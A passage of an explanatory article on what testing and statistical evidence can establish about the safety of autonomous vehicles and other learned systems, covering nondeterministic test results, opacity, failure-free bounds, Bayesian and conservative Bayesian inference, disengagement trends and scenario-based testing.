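# What validation can and cannot establish about autonomous systems with probabilistic and opaque behaviour

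## The claim to be validated and why variable, opaque behaviour makes it hard

An autonomous system, such as a driverless car, delivery robot or software agent, chooses and carries out its own actions without a person directing each one. Most current systems rely on machine learning, in which engineers adjust the numerical parameters of a general-purpose program until its outputs fit a large collection of examples, rather than writing rules for every case. Somebody then has to show that the resulting system is safe enough to use. Engineers divide that work into verification, which checks that a system meets its written specification, and validation, which checks that it is fit for its intended use. A system can pass verification and fail validation if the specification was wrong or incomplete.

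Learned systems are hard to validate because their performance is probabilistic and their workings are opaque. A developer can promise correct behaviour only at some rate, because behaviour varies with the inputs, the surroundings or randomness in the system itself. Nobody can tell from the internals why the system produced an output or what it will do on an untested input. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, the French railways and other firms, describes two similar differences from classical software: learning algorithms are stochastic, whereas classical software is essentially deterministic, and data rather than instructions determine how a learned component behaves.

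In June 2026 a United Nations vehicle-standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads that their system poses "no unreasonable risk" and drives at least as well as a competent human. WAM expected the rules to take effect in about a month, while an official of the responsible working party gave January 2027 as the date in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

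### The parts of a validation argument

A validation argument is the reasoning from evidence and stated assumptions to the claim that a system is fit for its intended use. Suppose a town wants to run a driverless shuttle between its railway station and its hospital, and the manufacturer claims 95% confidence that the shuttle causes at most one injury per million trips within its operational design domain.

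The claim needs definitions before anyone can test it. "Injury" might cover any harm that needs medical treatment, whether to a passenger or someone else, in a collision or a hard stop, and regardless of who was to blame. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the manufacturer intends the system to work. "95% confidence" means that if the true injury rate were higher than one per million, the test procedure would wrongly accept the shuttle at most 5% of the time. People often misread it as a 95% chance that this particular shuttle is safe.

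The evidence might be 200,000 trips with an attendant on board and no injury, though on statistics alone that is far too few. The assumptions are everything that must be true for those trips to support the claim: that they resembled the trips the shuttle will make in service, that the staff recorded every injury, that the attendant did not prevent any injuries without reporting it, and that nobody has changed the software since. The inference is the rule for getting from the evidence and assumptions to the claim, in this case a statistical calculation. Even accurate evidence can leave the claim unsupported if an assumption is false or the inference is invalid.

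Researchers on driverless vehicles have complained that these parts often go unstated. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes the work on testing as fragmented and insists that a test method must include explicit hypotheses about the system and criteria for validating them. The assumptions also differ between methods. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reviews several ways of assessing vehicle safety and finds that they typically need fully specified prior probabilities, detailed and well-classified data, or already validated simulation models.

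More testing does not solve this problem. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practice at several companies, concludes that the most fundamental difficulty is deciding whether the evidence suffices for a safety or release decision, and its participants reported no generally effective solution for acceptance criteria. The UN wording, "no unreasonable risk", does not set a numerical threshold either. Somebody had to choose one injury per million trips for the shuttle. Tests can provide evidence on whether the shuttle meets that figure, but they cannot show that the figure is tolerable.

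### From situations to a failure probability

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft UN text, notes that manufacturers must describe the operational design domain. For the shuttle, this could be a three-kilometre loop at speeds up to 25 km/h, day or night, in rain but not snow or ice. Such a description limits the situations the shuttle may meet but does not specify how often each occurs. Those frequencies make up the operational profile, the probability distribution of situations the system meets in use.

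Engineers describe situations as scenarios, which are courses of events such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. A logical scenario gives ranges for its parameters, such as the shuttle travelling at 10 to 25 km/h and the pedestrian appearing 5 to 30 metres ahead. A concrete scenario fixes exact values, say 18 km/h and 12 metres. Even a concrete scenario leaves much unspecified, including the pedestrian's coat, the angle of the sun and the state of the shuttle's computer at that instant, so its outcome is itself probabilistic.

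The failure probability is the chance of a defined harmful or unsafe event per mile, trip or scenario drawn from the operational profile. If q(s) is the share of trips of type s, and f(s) is the chance of an injury on a trip of that type, the failure probability per trip is

p = sum over all s of q(s) × f(s)

Suppose that on 1% of trips somebody steps out from behind a parked vehicle, and the chance of an injury on those trips is 40 in a million. On the other 99% it is 0.5 in a million. Then p = 0.01 × 40 + 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.9 per million, and the shuttle meets its target. If a school then opens on the route and the share of step-out trips rises to 3%, the failure probability becomes about 1.7 per million and the claim is false, even though the shuttle has not changed. A failure probability therefore depends on both the system and the profile, and evidence gathered under one profile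 does not automatically apply to another.

Residual risk is broader, covering both the probability and the severity of the harm that remains after the developer and operator have taken all their safety measures. For the shuttle, these measures might include the speed limit, a soft bumper and an emergency stop button. Two shuttles can have the same failure probability of 0.9 per million even if one causes sprained wrists and the other causes deaths. The shuttle's target counts injuries regardless of severity, so meeting it would establish only part of the residual risk.

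### Why a repeated test can give a different result

Suppose the shuttle stops for a dummy pedestrian on a test track on Monday but hits it on Tuesday, with the same software and test script. We can look for the cause in three places.

One source of variable behaviour is randomness in the algorithm. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) give the example of a path planner that generates candidate routes at random, scores them and picks the best. An engineer who controls the random number generator may be able to reproduce the planner's behaviour in an isolated test. But they warn that reproducing a test of a whole vehicle can be essentially impossible, because its behaviour also depends on the exact starting conditions.

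Sensitivity to small input changes has a similar effect, even without random numbers. A component that always gives the same output for the same input can still behave erratically on the road, where no input recurs exactly. *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes perception software that misses objects after slight haze or defocus, and notes that a system may detect a pedestrian in one image but miss the same pedestrian in another that looks almost the same to a person.

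The remaining cause is variation in the environment, such as pedestrians hesitating, other drivers braking late, or rain setting in. Engineers cannot remove this variation, because the shuttle is meant to cope with it.

An experiment on Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, shows how the causes combine. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran one simulated scenario 20 times with the same version of the software. The car had to get round a stationary vehicle and then deal with another waiting at a red light. In 16 runs it pulled in behind the waiting vehicle and avoided a collision. In the other four it drew up alongside, turned left from a lane meant for going straight on, and hit the vehicle it had cut off. Apollo's planning module, which makes these decisions, is deterministic, and the variation came from timing. The modules for position, perception,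 prediction and planning run in parallel and exchange messages with delays that differ slightly from run to run, so the planner works from a slightly different snapshot of the scene each time.

If the true chance of a collision in that scenario is 20% and the runs are independent, a single test has an 80% chance of passing, and three tests have about a 51% chance of all passing. A test programme that runs each scenario once would probably record this one as safe.

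Huai and colleagues then examined 6,158 scenarios produced by eight test-generation tools. In the first run, 658 ended in a collision, but only 471 of those (71.6%) collided again in all nine further runs. The tools search for scenarios that cause failures, so these figures don't indicate how often Apollo would crash in ordinary traffic. The team also reconstructed the planner's inputs from recorded messages and fed them back to it, which reproduced the faulty plan in all 658 cases on every attempt. This helps engineers fix the fault, but it doesn't show how often such inputs arise in use, and the failure probability depends on that frequency.

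Some of the variation comes from the test equipment, so a result that changes between runs is poor evidence that the vehicle's own behaviour varies until someone has checked the simulator. *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, reports on 220 short scenarios, each run ten times with the same driving program in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. In 96 of them (43.6%), the number of safety violations changed between runs. In one case, a neighbouring car sometimes got ahead and cut in, which led to a severe collision, and sometimes stayed behind, which led to a milder one. With a different driving program and simpler scenarios in another simulator, MetaDrive, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios varied. In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, the repeated runs diverged within the first few recorded steps, which the team attributes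 to how the simulator starts up. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists more such causes for a small mobile robot, including the physics engine, floating-point arithmetic and communication delays.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) argues that vehicle testing must move from deterministic assessment to probabilistic evaluation because deep learning models are inherently nondeterministic. The conclusion is sound, but variation in the inputs is a better reason for it. Street conditions change from one drive to the next, so even a network that always responded identically to the same input would need probabilistic evaluation. The paper's reason is weaker. Osikowicz and colleagues compared repeated runs of 1,500 scenarios in MetaDrive, where the driver was a small neural network. Runs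 diverged in 71 scenarios, and in only 9 of those because of the driver's own actions.

### What opacity takes away from a passed test

Engineers have long dealt with variable inputs in conventional software without testing every input. Suppose the shuttle has a hand-written rule to brake if the distance to an obstacle is less than the stopping distance plus two metres. A tester tries obstacles at 5, 10 and 20 metres. An engineer then reads the code, sees a single comparison with no special cases, and concludes that the rule will also work at 7.3 metres. The tests would not justify that conclusion without the readable design and a written requirement that says what "work" means.

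In the V model, the standard development process in safety engineering, engineers refine requirements into specifications and finally code, then trace each test back to a requirement at the same level. Koopman and Wagner point out that this tracing breaks down for a learned component, because the training data are the requirements. The shuttle's camera software learns to recognise pedestrians from a large set of labelled pictures rather than a written definition, and nobody knows whether the set is complete. If it lacks a moderately rare case, such as a person carrying a ladder, the software may not behave as its developers expect. Even when two pictures look "almost the same" to a person, the software may treat them differently.

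The same mismatch appears in learning theory. Let f be the ideal function from camera images to correct answers. Delseny and colleagues divide the gap between f and the function the software computes into three errors. The approximation error is the distance from f to the closest function that the chosen model type can represent. The estimation error is the further distance from there to the best function that the training data allow, and it exists because those data are only a sample. The optimisation error is the remaining distance to the function that the training procedure found. A test shows the combined effect of the three errors on the test images, but because f is unknown, nobody can calculate their effect on all other images.

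Koopman and Wagner identify a second problem with applying ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, to driverless vehicles. The standard bases the required rigour of development partly on "controllability", meaning how well a driver could prevent harm when something fails. A driverless vehicle may have no controllability, for example because its passenger is asleep.

Without a readable design, passing a test is weaker evidence than it seems. Koopman, Kane and Black ask how anyone knows that a vehicle passed for the right reason. It may have detected the pedestrian and steered away. But its random planner may also have happened to choose a path that missed the pedestrian, or it may have reacted to something unrelated in the scene and taken a safe path by luck. It may also have over-fitted to the test, much as a student memorises the answers to a known exam. Suppose the shuttle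 stops for the track's dummy 50 times out of 50 because its software has learned to recognise the yellow frame that holds the dummy up. Those results would not show whether it would stop for a child on the street.

A common remedy is to vary the test at random. Koopman, Kane and Black accept this only if the variation covers every relevant aspect. Changing the layout of the junction, for instance, will probably not reveal software that has over-fitted to the look of the dummy. They also point out that when many responses to a situation are acceptable, the test needs an algorithm to classify each response as acceptable or not, and an error in that algorithm can let an unsafe vehicle pass. The CARLA version that Osikowicz and colleagues used, for example, has a known fault in its collision detection.

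If the tests are a random sample from the operational profile, it doesn't matter whether the system passed some of them by luck, because luck will occur about as often in service and the measured rate already includes it. This is called operational testing. It treats the system as a sealed box, so opacity doesn't weaken it as long as the system and the profile stay the same. But it can require a very large amount of testing. Koopman and Wagner used New York's taxis as an example. The 13,437 vehicles drive about 941 million miles a year, and in 2015 they had seven crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Koopman and Wagner calculated that a driverless fleet would have to cover 401 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that it does at least as well. The whole taxi fleet takes about five months to drive that far. They called even that figure optimistic, since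 it assumes representative testing and independent random faults.

Developers therefore rely heavily on directed testing, choosing situations that seem likely to reveal faults. Because these tests are not a random sample, developers can generalise to untested situations only if they understand why the system passed, and opacity prevents them from understanding this. Koopman, Kane and Black leave open whether a solution requires explainable AI, which tries to make the reasons for a model's outputs intelligible. But they think any plan that uses less than a statistically valid amount of driving will probably have to show that the vehicle passed each type of test because it operated safely.

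One reader with a background in railway signalling commented on their article, objecting that nondeterministic algorithms have no place in safety-critical systems. That may well be right for a shuttle on a fenced track. That rule is hard to follow on an open street, where the shuttle has to recognise people in camera images, a task that Delseny and colleagues count among those that classical programming handles poorly.

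It makes sense to ask of any evidence which claim it bears on, which assumptions it needs and what would overturn them. The 50 stops on the test track are direct evidence only that this version of the shuttle usually stops for this dummy at these speeds. Using them to support the claim of one injury per million trips requires assuming that the shuttle stopped because it detected a person and that the track covers the ways people step into the road. A single run in which the shuttle hits a dummy without a yellow frame would overturn the first assumption. Street recordings of people stepping out closer to the shuttle than the dummy did would overturn the second.

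## Statistical theory of failure-free operation

Operational testing requires counting only the trips the system made and the trips that ended in a failure. The best possible result is no failures, and how much that proves depends on the number of trips.

### The failure-free bound

Let p again be the shuttle's failure probability per trip, so that 1 − p is its chance of completing a trip without an injury. If p is the same for every trip, and the outcome of one trip has no influence on another, the chance of n injury-free trips in a row is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one injury is therefore

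C = 1 − (1 − p)^n

C is the confidence level. For 95% confidence, the test must be long enough for C to reach 0.95 when p is exactly at the limit in the claim. Solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is about 3/p for 95% confidence. Conversely, n trips without a failure give a failure-free bound of about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 becomes 4.6 for 99% confidence and 0.7 for 50%.

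To show that it meets a limit of one injury per million trips, the shuttle needs about 3.0 million trips without an injury. The 200,000 trips with an attendant on board give an upper bound of 15 injuries per million trips. Ten shuttles making 40 trips a day each would take more than 20 years to make 3.0 million trips.

The test can also fail shuttles that meet the target. A shuttle with a true rate of 0.9 injuries per million trips meets it, but has only about a 7% chance of completing 3.0 million trips without an injury. Even at 0.1 per million, the chance is about 74%. The manufacturer can allow for some bad luck by planning a longer test that permits one injury in 4.7 million trips or two in 6.3 million. Either way, a shuttle must be much safer than the target to be likely to pass.

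### Deaths per mile and failures per hour

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same formula to deaths on American roads. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. A fleet of driverless vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

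Less severe harms are much easier to test for because they happen more often. Human driving resulted in 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in the same year, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to demonstrate that rate. Kalra and Paddock considered a few million miles feasible, but warned that such figures are lower bounds because they assume a perfect record. Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015 and had been in 11 crashes.

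A clean record shows only that the rate is probably below some limit. Measuring the rate takes far longer, because the precision of an estimate depends on the number of events counted. If a fleet has x deaths, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96/√x of the estimate. A margin of 20% therefore requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At the human rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number, which would take the same hundred vehicles about 400 years. A safer fleet would take even longer because it would have fewer deaths per mile.

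Software engineers had met the same limit two decades earlier. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their interest began with requirements that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. Such a strict requirement makes sense for airliners because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a given system.

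In the original paper, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing is likely to keep going. For an observer with no other knowledge of the program, they derived the chance of surviving another t hours as

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. Establishing the same odds for a billion hours would require watching the program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. By the same formula, the shuttle, which has completed 200,000 trips without an injury, has a 50% chance of completing the next 200,000 without one.

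In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper also from 1993, Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion by calculating test durations. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour mission has a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. If engineers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs. If a system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testing takes only 16 days. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so its testing can't be shortened this way, and much the same is true of a driverless vehicle.

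Littlewood and Strigini quote the airliner software guidance of the time, which set no numerical requirement for software errors because no available method could support one, and relied on good development practice instead. British nuclear guidelines told designers never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so the rest of the plant had to provide the remaining safety. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial standard IEC 61508 still recommends probabilistic testing most strongly at its strictest safety level, while acknowledging that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

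### Two meanings of 95% confidence

The failure-free bound belongs to classical statistics, where the failure probability is a fixed unknown number and "95% confidence" describes the test. A Bayesian describes uncertainty about the failure probability with a probability distribution. The distribution before the test is the prior, and Bayes' theorem combines it with the test results to give the posterior. To a Bayesian, 95% confidence means a 95% probability, given the prior and the results, that the shuttle meets its target.

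The two figures can differ greatly. Suppose 10 of 100 shuttle designs cause one injury per 100 million trips and the other 90 cause slightly more than one per million. Each design is tested for 3.0 million trips and passes if it causes no injuries. About 97% of the good designs pass, which is nearly ten. About 5% of the bad designs, or four or five, also pass by luck. Nearly a third of the designs that pass are therefore bad, even though the test had a confidence level of 95%. If 90 designs had been good and 10 bad, fewer than one in a hundred of those passing would be bad. The classical calculation is the same in both cases because it takes no account of how common good designs are.

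Using that information requires a prior, and when there are few failures the choice of prior largely determines the answer. The uniform prior, a common choice, treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely and gives almost exactly the classical result of 3.0 million trips. It is less neutral than it looks, because it implies a 99% belief before testing that the shuttle injures somebody on more than one trip in a hundred. No responsible manufacturer would put such a shuttle on the road. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to values near 0 and 1 and reduces the requirement to 1.9 million trips.

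With no failures, the uniform prior requires 56% more testing than the Jeffreys prior. The choice of prior matters less as failures accumulate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated the miles needed to support claims about fatalities under both priors. The uniform prior required about 21% more miles after one death, but only about 1% more after 43 deaths. The prior matters most when the data contain no deaths, which is the result developers of safety-critical systems hope for.

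An assessor can also choose a prior that favours safe systems. Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, used a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. After k hazardous events in n tests, the parameters become α + k and β + n. This makes the calculation easy, and Morton and colleagues consider it an advantage that the assessor's beliefs are explicit. But β then has the same effect as tests already completed. If the shuttle's manufacturer chooses α = 1 and β = 2 million trips, it credits itself with 2 million injury-free trips that no shuttle made, and needs only 1.0 million real trips to reach 95%.

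### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers seldom know enough to justify a complete curve. In the talk *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, Strigini objects that engineers are usually told to "pretend they know more than they do". Zhao, Strigini and colleagues developed a method called conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the beliefs they can defend and then accept the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with those beliefs.

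Before road testing, the assessor has a partial belief about how likely the vehicle is to fail. The assessor has confidence θ that the developers achieved their target, a very low failure probability ε. The assessor also sets a floor below which no real vehicle's failure probability could go, since a tyre can burst even if the software is perfect. In Zhao and colleagues' main example, ε is 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles (a hundredth of the rate for human drivers), θ is 90%, and the floor is one death per 10¹⁵ miles.

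These statements fix how much probability lies on each side of ε, but not how it is distributed within each side, so infinitely many priors fit them. Some put most of the 90% far below ε, while others concentrate it just below ε. The remaining 10% could lie anywhere from slightly above ε to certain failure on every mile.

The method then uses the prior in this set that gives the lowest posterior confidence in the claim. Zhao and colleagues proved that, for a record with no failures, this prior puts all its probability on two points. It places the favourable probability θ at ε, the least safe value that still meets the goal, and the remaining 1 − θ just above p, the limit in the claim. A vehicle that is barely too dangerous is the hardest to distinguish from a safe one by failure-free driving, because it too will usually drive for a long time without killing anyone.

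Bayes' theorem then gives the confidence after n failure-free miles:

confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

As odds, a prior confidence of 90% is 9 to 1 and the required 95% is 19 to 1, so the evidence from driving has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. If the claim is that the vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers, that takes 69 million fatality-free miles, a quarter of RAND's 275 million. A prior confidence of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, so the evidence has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

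The table applies the calculations to the shuttle's target and to the human fatality rate. In the conservative rows, the developers' goal is 100 times safer than the claimed limit.

| Calculation | Injury-free shuttle trips | Fatality-free miles |
|---|---|---|
| Classical bound, or uniform prior | 3.0 million | 275 million |
| Jeffreys prior | 1.9 million | 176 million |
| Conservative, 90% prior confidence | 0.75 million | 69 million |
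| Conservative, 50% prior confidence | 3.0 million | 273 million |
| Conservative, 10% prior confidence | 5.2 million | 476 million |

The reduction in required miles comes almost entirely from the prior. The classical calculation gives only 53% confidence after 69 million miles. For the shuttle, an assessor who starts 90% confident and sees 200,000 failure-free trips ends just under 92% confident. Conservative Bayesian inference protects against errors in details of the prior that the assessor left unstated, but if the 90% is too high, the conclusion will be too.

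Zhao and colleagues suggest deriving the 90% from evidence about simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means, or from the record of similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini show how many past successes such a record would need. If n out of n comparable projects have succeeded and the assessor knows nothing else, the expected chance of success for the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%, and 98 out of 98 give 99%. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that software projects are similar enough to justify this calculation, since nobody has a convincing way to measure their similarity. Strigini also concedes in his talk that the strong prior claims needed for extreme requirements are not yet commonly believable.

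The method also cannot support a claimed limit stricter than ε, no matter how much failure-free driving the vehicle completes, because the stated beliefs allow for a vehicle that only just meets the goal.

Which prior is conservative also depends on the claim. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst-case prior for the chance that a system will complete its next m uses without failing. This prior places the unfavourable probability on a failure probability far enough above the limit to threaten the next m uses, but low enough for the clean record to be believable. A system just above the limit would probably complete those uses anyway. For a shuttle with 200,000 clean trips, 90% prior confidence and a goal of one injury per 100 million trips, the paper's formula gives at least a 97% chance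 that the next 200,000 trips will also be free of injury. The formula for an observer without prior knowledge gave 50%.

Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst-case prior for one question to answer another produces optimistic errors. Records that lack detail can do the same. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad consider a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the main system's outputs and can override them. The monitor may intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should. An invented log of 50,000 decisions contains two errors of each kind, but a coarser log would record four failures without distinguishing between the kinds. Salako and Muhammad found that assessors who try to use coarse data cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

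### What one failure costs

Zhao and colleagues imagine that the vehicle in the main example kills somebody, and that the company finds no fault in the design, attributes the death to bad luck, and asks to continue testing until it can make its original claim again. Their formula then requires about 1.56 billion miles in total instead of 69 million. The classical requirement rises less, from 275 million to about 435 million.

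The difference comes from the floor, which had no effect on the answer while the record contained no deaths. It allows for a vehicle that kills only one person in 10¹⁵ miles. Such a vehicle would almost never have produced this death, so if the favourable 90% of the assessor's belief lies at that rate, the death is strong evidence against it. Raising the floor to one death per 10¹² miles would reduce the total from 1.56 billion miles to about 0.92 billion. An assessor therefore needs a good argument for the floor, which hardly anyone would have examined before the accident.

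The same thing happens with the shuttle, which needed about 755,000 trips without an injury, given 90% prior confidence. If it injures one person, and the floor is one injury per 10 billion trips, it needs about 10 million trips in total. Zhao and colleagues defend this strictness on public safety grounds, because it avoids hidden optimistic assumptions. They also note that an assessor who can justify further beliefs will get a less pessimistic answer. Evidence that the shuttle's injury rate is unlikely to be near the floor would greatly reduce the number of trips required.

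### A new version or a new city

The calculations so far assume one unchanging shuttle on one route. If the manufacturer updates the software every month and restarts the count each time, ten shuttles will make about 12,000 trips per version. Even if none causes an injury, the bound is 250 injuries per million trips. Strigini calls it crazy to treat an upgraded vehicle as if it had no experience, but he also asks how much the earlier operation proves.

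Zhao and colleagues extended their method to two failure probabilities, one for the old version and one for the new. The assessor keeps the earlier belief about the old version and adds a confidence φ that the new one is no worse. The same mathematics applies when an unchanged vehicle moves to a new city, with φ as the confidence that the new city is no more dangerous for it.

Suppose the old version of a vehicle has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, just enough for 95% confidence that it matches human drivers. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full and the new version needs no further driving. If φ is 99%, the new version has to drive about 19 million fatality-free miles, and if φ is 80%, about 170 million. For the shuttle, whose old version made 755,000 clean trips, the new version needs about 210,000 clean trips at 99% and 1.9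 million at 80%.

The figure of 170 million is higher than the 69 million needed for a vehicle with no history because the assessor starts from a weaker belief. For the vehicle with no history, the assessor was 90% confident that its developers had made it 100 times safer than human drivers. For the new version, the assessor has replaced this belief with 80% confidence that it is no worse than its predecessor. The remaining 20% allows for a worst case in which the old version was nearly perfect and the update made the vehicle slightly too dangerous. A long clean record for the old version cannot rule this out, and even makes it more credible, because it suggests that the old version was nearly perfect.

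More driving with the old version therefore helps only when the assessor is already confident about the change. At 99% confidence, about 93 million failure-free miles on the old version would remove the need for any on the new one. At 80%, the formula requires at least about 160 million miles on the new version, however far the old one has driven. A manufacturer that updates often would gain more from evidence that each update does no harm than from more miles on the old version. Later work has looked for better ways to use evidence from before a change. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* cites one study that assumes the change is an improvement, and another that combines evidence from earlier operation with prior confidence that the software is free of faults.

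### Independence and a constant rate

Every number above holds only if trips are independent. Software failures often share a cause, such as roadworks that the shuttle misreads until somebody notices. Suppose that injuries therefore come in clusters of three. At an average of one injury per million trips, there is one cluster per 3 million trips, so a shuttle can go much longer before its first injury. To rule out that rate with 95% confidence, the manufacturer would need 9.0 million injury-free trips instead of 3.0 million.

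Zhao and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that independence might hold only very approximately and promised to study the effect. Salako and Muhammad report that Salako and Zhao did so in 2023 and 2024, using a more general model in which the outcome of one use can depend on the last, and found that small departures from independence can significantly affect conservative conclusions. In the 2026 paper on data fidelity, Salako and Muhammad call the assumption "only approximate, at best" for successive decisions by a vehicle's runtime monitor. They propose that the assessor treat independence as another belief, assign it a degree of confidence, and check how the conclusion changes with that confidence.

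In some systems, engineers can test for dependence directly by measuring whether a failure on one mission makes failure on later missions more likely. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) did this for software agents in 19 combinations of agent and test condition, and the correlation between successive missions never exceeded 0.055. The largest design effect, the factor by which dependence inflates the variance of an estimate, was 1.15. A confidence interval that assumes independence is then about 7% too narrow, which did not change any of the paper's conclusions.

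This is reassuring for those agents, but the check can't be done on a record without failures, because every outcome is the same and there is nothing to correlate. The shuttle's manufacturer would have to use other knowledge to argue for independence, for example that staff investigate every near miss before the next trip.

A constant failure probability is an equally strong assumption. Variation during the test is not a problem in itself, because a failure-free record still limits the average failure rate over the trips that the shuttle made. But that limit may not apply in service if the mixture of trips is different. Morton and colleagues, whose model assumes uniform testing across the operational design domain, warn that favouring some scenarios in testing can lead to wrong conclusions. For example, the trips that the shuttle made before the school opened on its route would not have revealed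 the higher injury rate afterwards.

Zhao and colleagues offer a partial defence. If a simple safety subsystem prevents most accidents, the overall failure probability might stay roughly constant while the machine-learning software around it changes. They call this a first approximation, because new software gives the subsystem different failures to catch. The length of the tests makes the assumption harder to believe. Ten shuttles would need 20 years or more to make 3.0 million trips. In that time the town would acquire new junctions and new kinds of vehicles, and the manufacturer would be unlikely to leave its software unchanged.

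### Falling disengagement rates

Deaths and injuries are too rare to count, but disengagements are more frequent and could be counted instead. During road tests of driverless vehicles, a trained driver usually sits ready to take over. A disengagement is a switch from automated to human control, either because the vehicle detects a problem or because the driver decides to intervene. Companies testing on public roads in California have to report disengagements, which have generally become less frequent per mile as the technology has matured.

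Zhao and colleagues had earlier fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of disengagement data from Waymo, an American robotaxi company. Such models predict the time to the next failure from the times between past ones. They found the models useful for planning future tests but argued firmly against using them to decide whether a vehicle is safe.

One reason is that a disengagement depends on the driver as well as the vehicle. A nervous driver may take over when there is no danger, and an inattentive one may miss a danger that happens to cause no harm. As the vehicle improves, the driver has less to do and may become slower to notice danger or trust the vehicle more. Suppose that the shuttle used to create 100 dangerous situations per million trips, of which the attendant missed 1%. After an update it creates 50, but the attendant, who now trusts it, misses 4%. Interventions fall from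 99 to 48 per million trips, while missed dangers double from one to two. If the town then removed the attendant because interventions had fallen, nobody would be there to intervene in any of the 50. A company judged by its disengagement rate also has a reason to discourage its drivers from intervening.

The other reason, which applies even to perfect data, is that a downward trend over many updates does not mean that every update was an improvement, and the safety of the vehicle on the road today depends on the latest one. A model fitted to earlier versions cannot show that the newest version is much worse until that version fails. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about ordinary software in 1993. They noted that most growth models assumed that repairs succeed or averaged out the ones that did not, although there is no limit to how much damage a bad repair can do.

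Reliability also grows more slowly as testing continues, because frequent faults show up early and later repairs remove rarer ones. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364 units. Reliability increased less than fourfold for almost twelve times as much testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trends for six experimental programs to the reliability required of flight software. Even if the trends continued perfectly, it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing to find the last fault that engineers needed to remove.

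Zhao and colleagues see one legitimate use for a trend, supplying the prior belief for conservative Bayesian inference. The company would first have to remove the needless interventions from its records and add the dangers that the drivers missed. It would also have to show that past predictions the model had made with 99% confidence were right about 99% of the time. Researchers have seldom checked growth models at such high confidence levels.

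## Tests against a finite set of scenarios

Supporting the claim about the shuttle on statistics alone would take about 3.0 million injury-free trips, most of them without any dangerous events. Developers therefore draw up a scenario catalogue, a list of the situations that seem to matter, and test the vehicle on each one, mostly in simulation and partly on test tracks. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that developers who test this way cannot yet determine when to stop testing, how much risk remains afterwards, whether the tests improve safety more than ordinary driving would, or how much an inaccurate simulator distorts the result.

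### Building a catalogue

The method goes back to PEGASUS, a research project on highly automated driving. According to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026), PEGASUS divided the continuous space of possible traffic situations into separate logical scenarios because testing by distance driven was impractical. Ničković's *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) lists four levels of detail for scenarios: functional, abstract, logical and concrete. A functional scenario is a description in ordinary language, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van". An abstract scenario expresses this as constraints that a computer can process.

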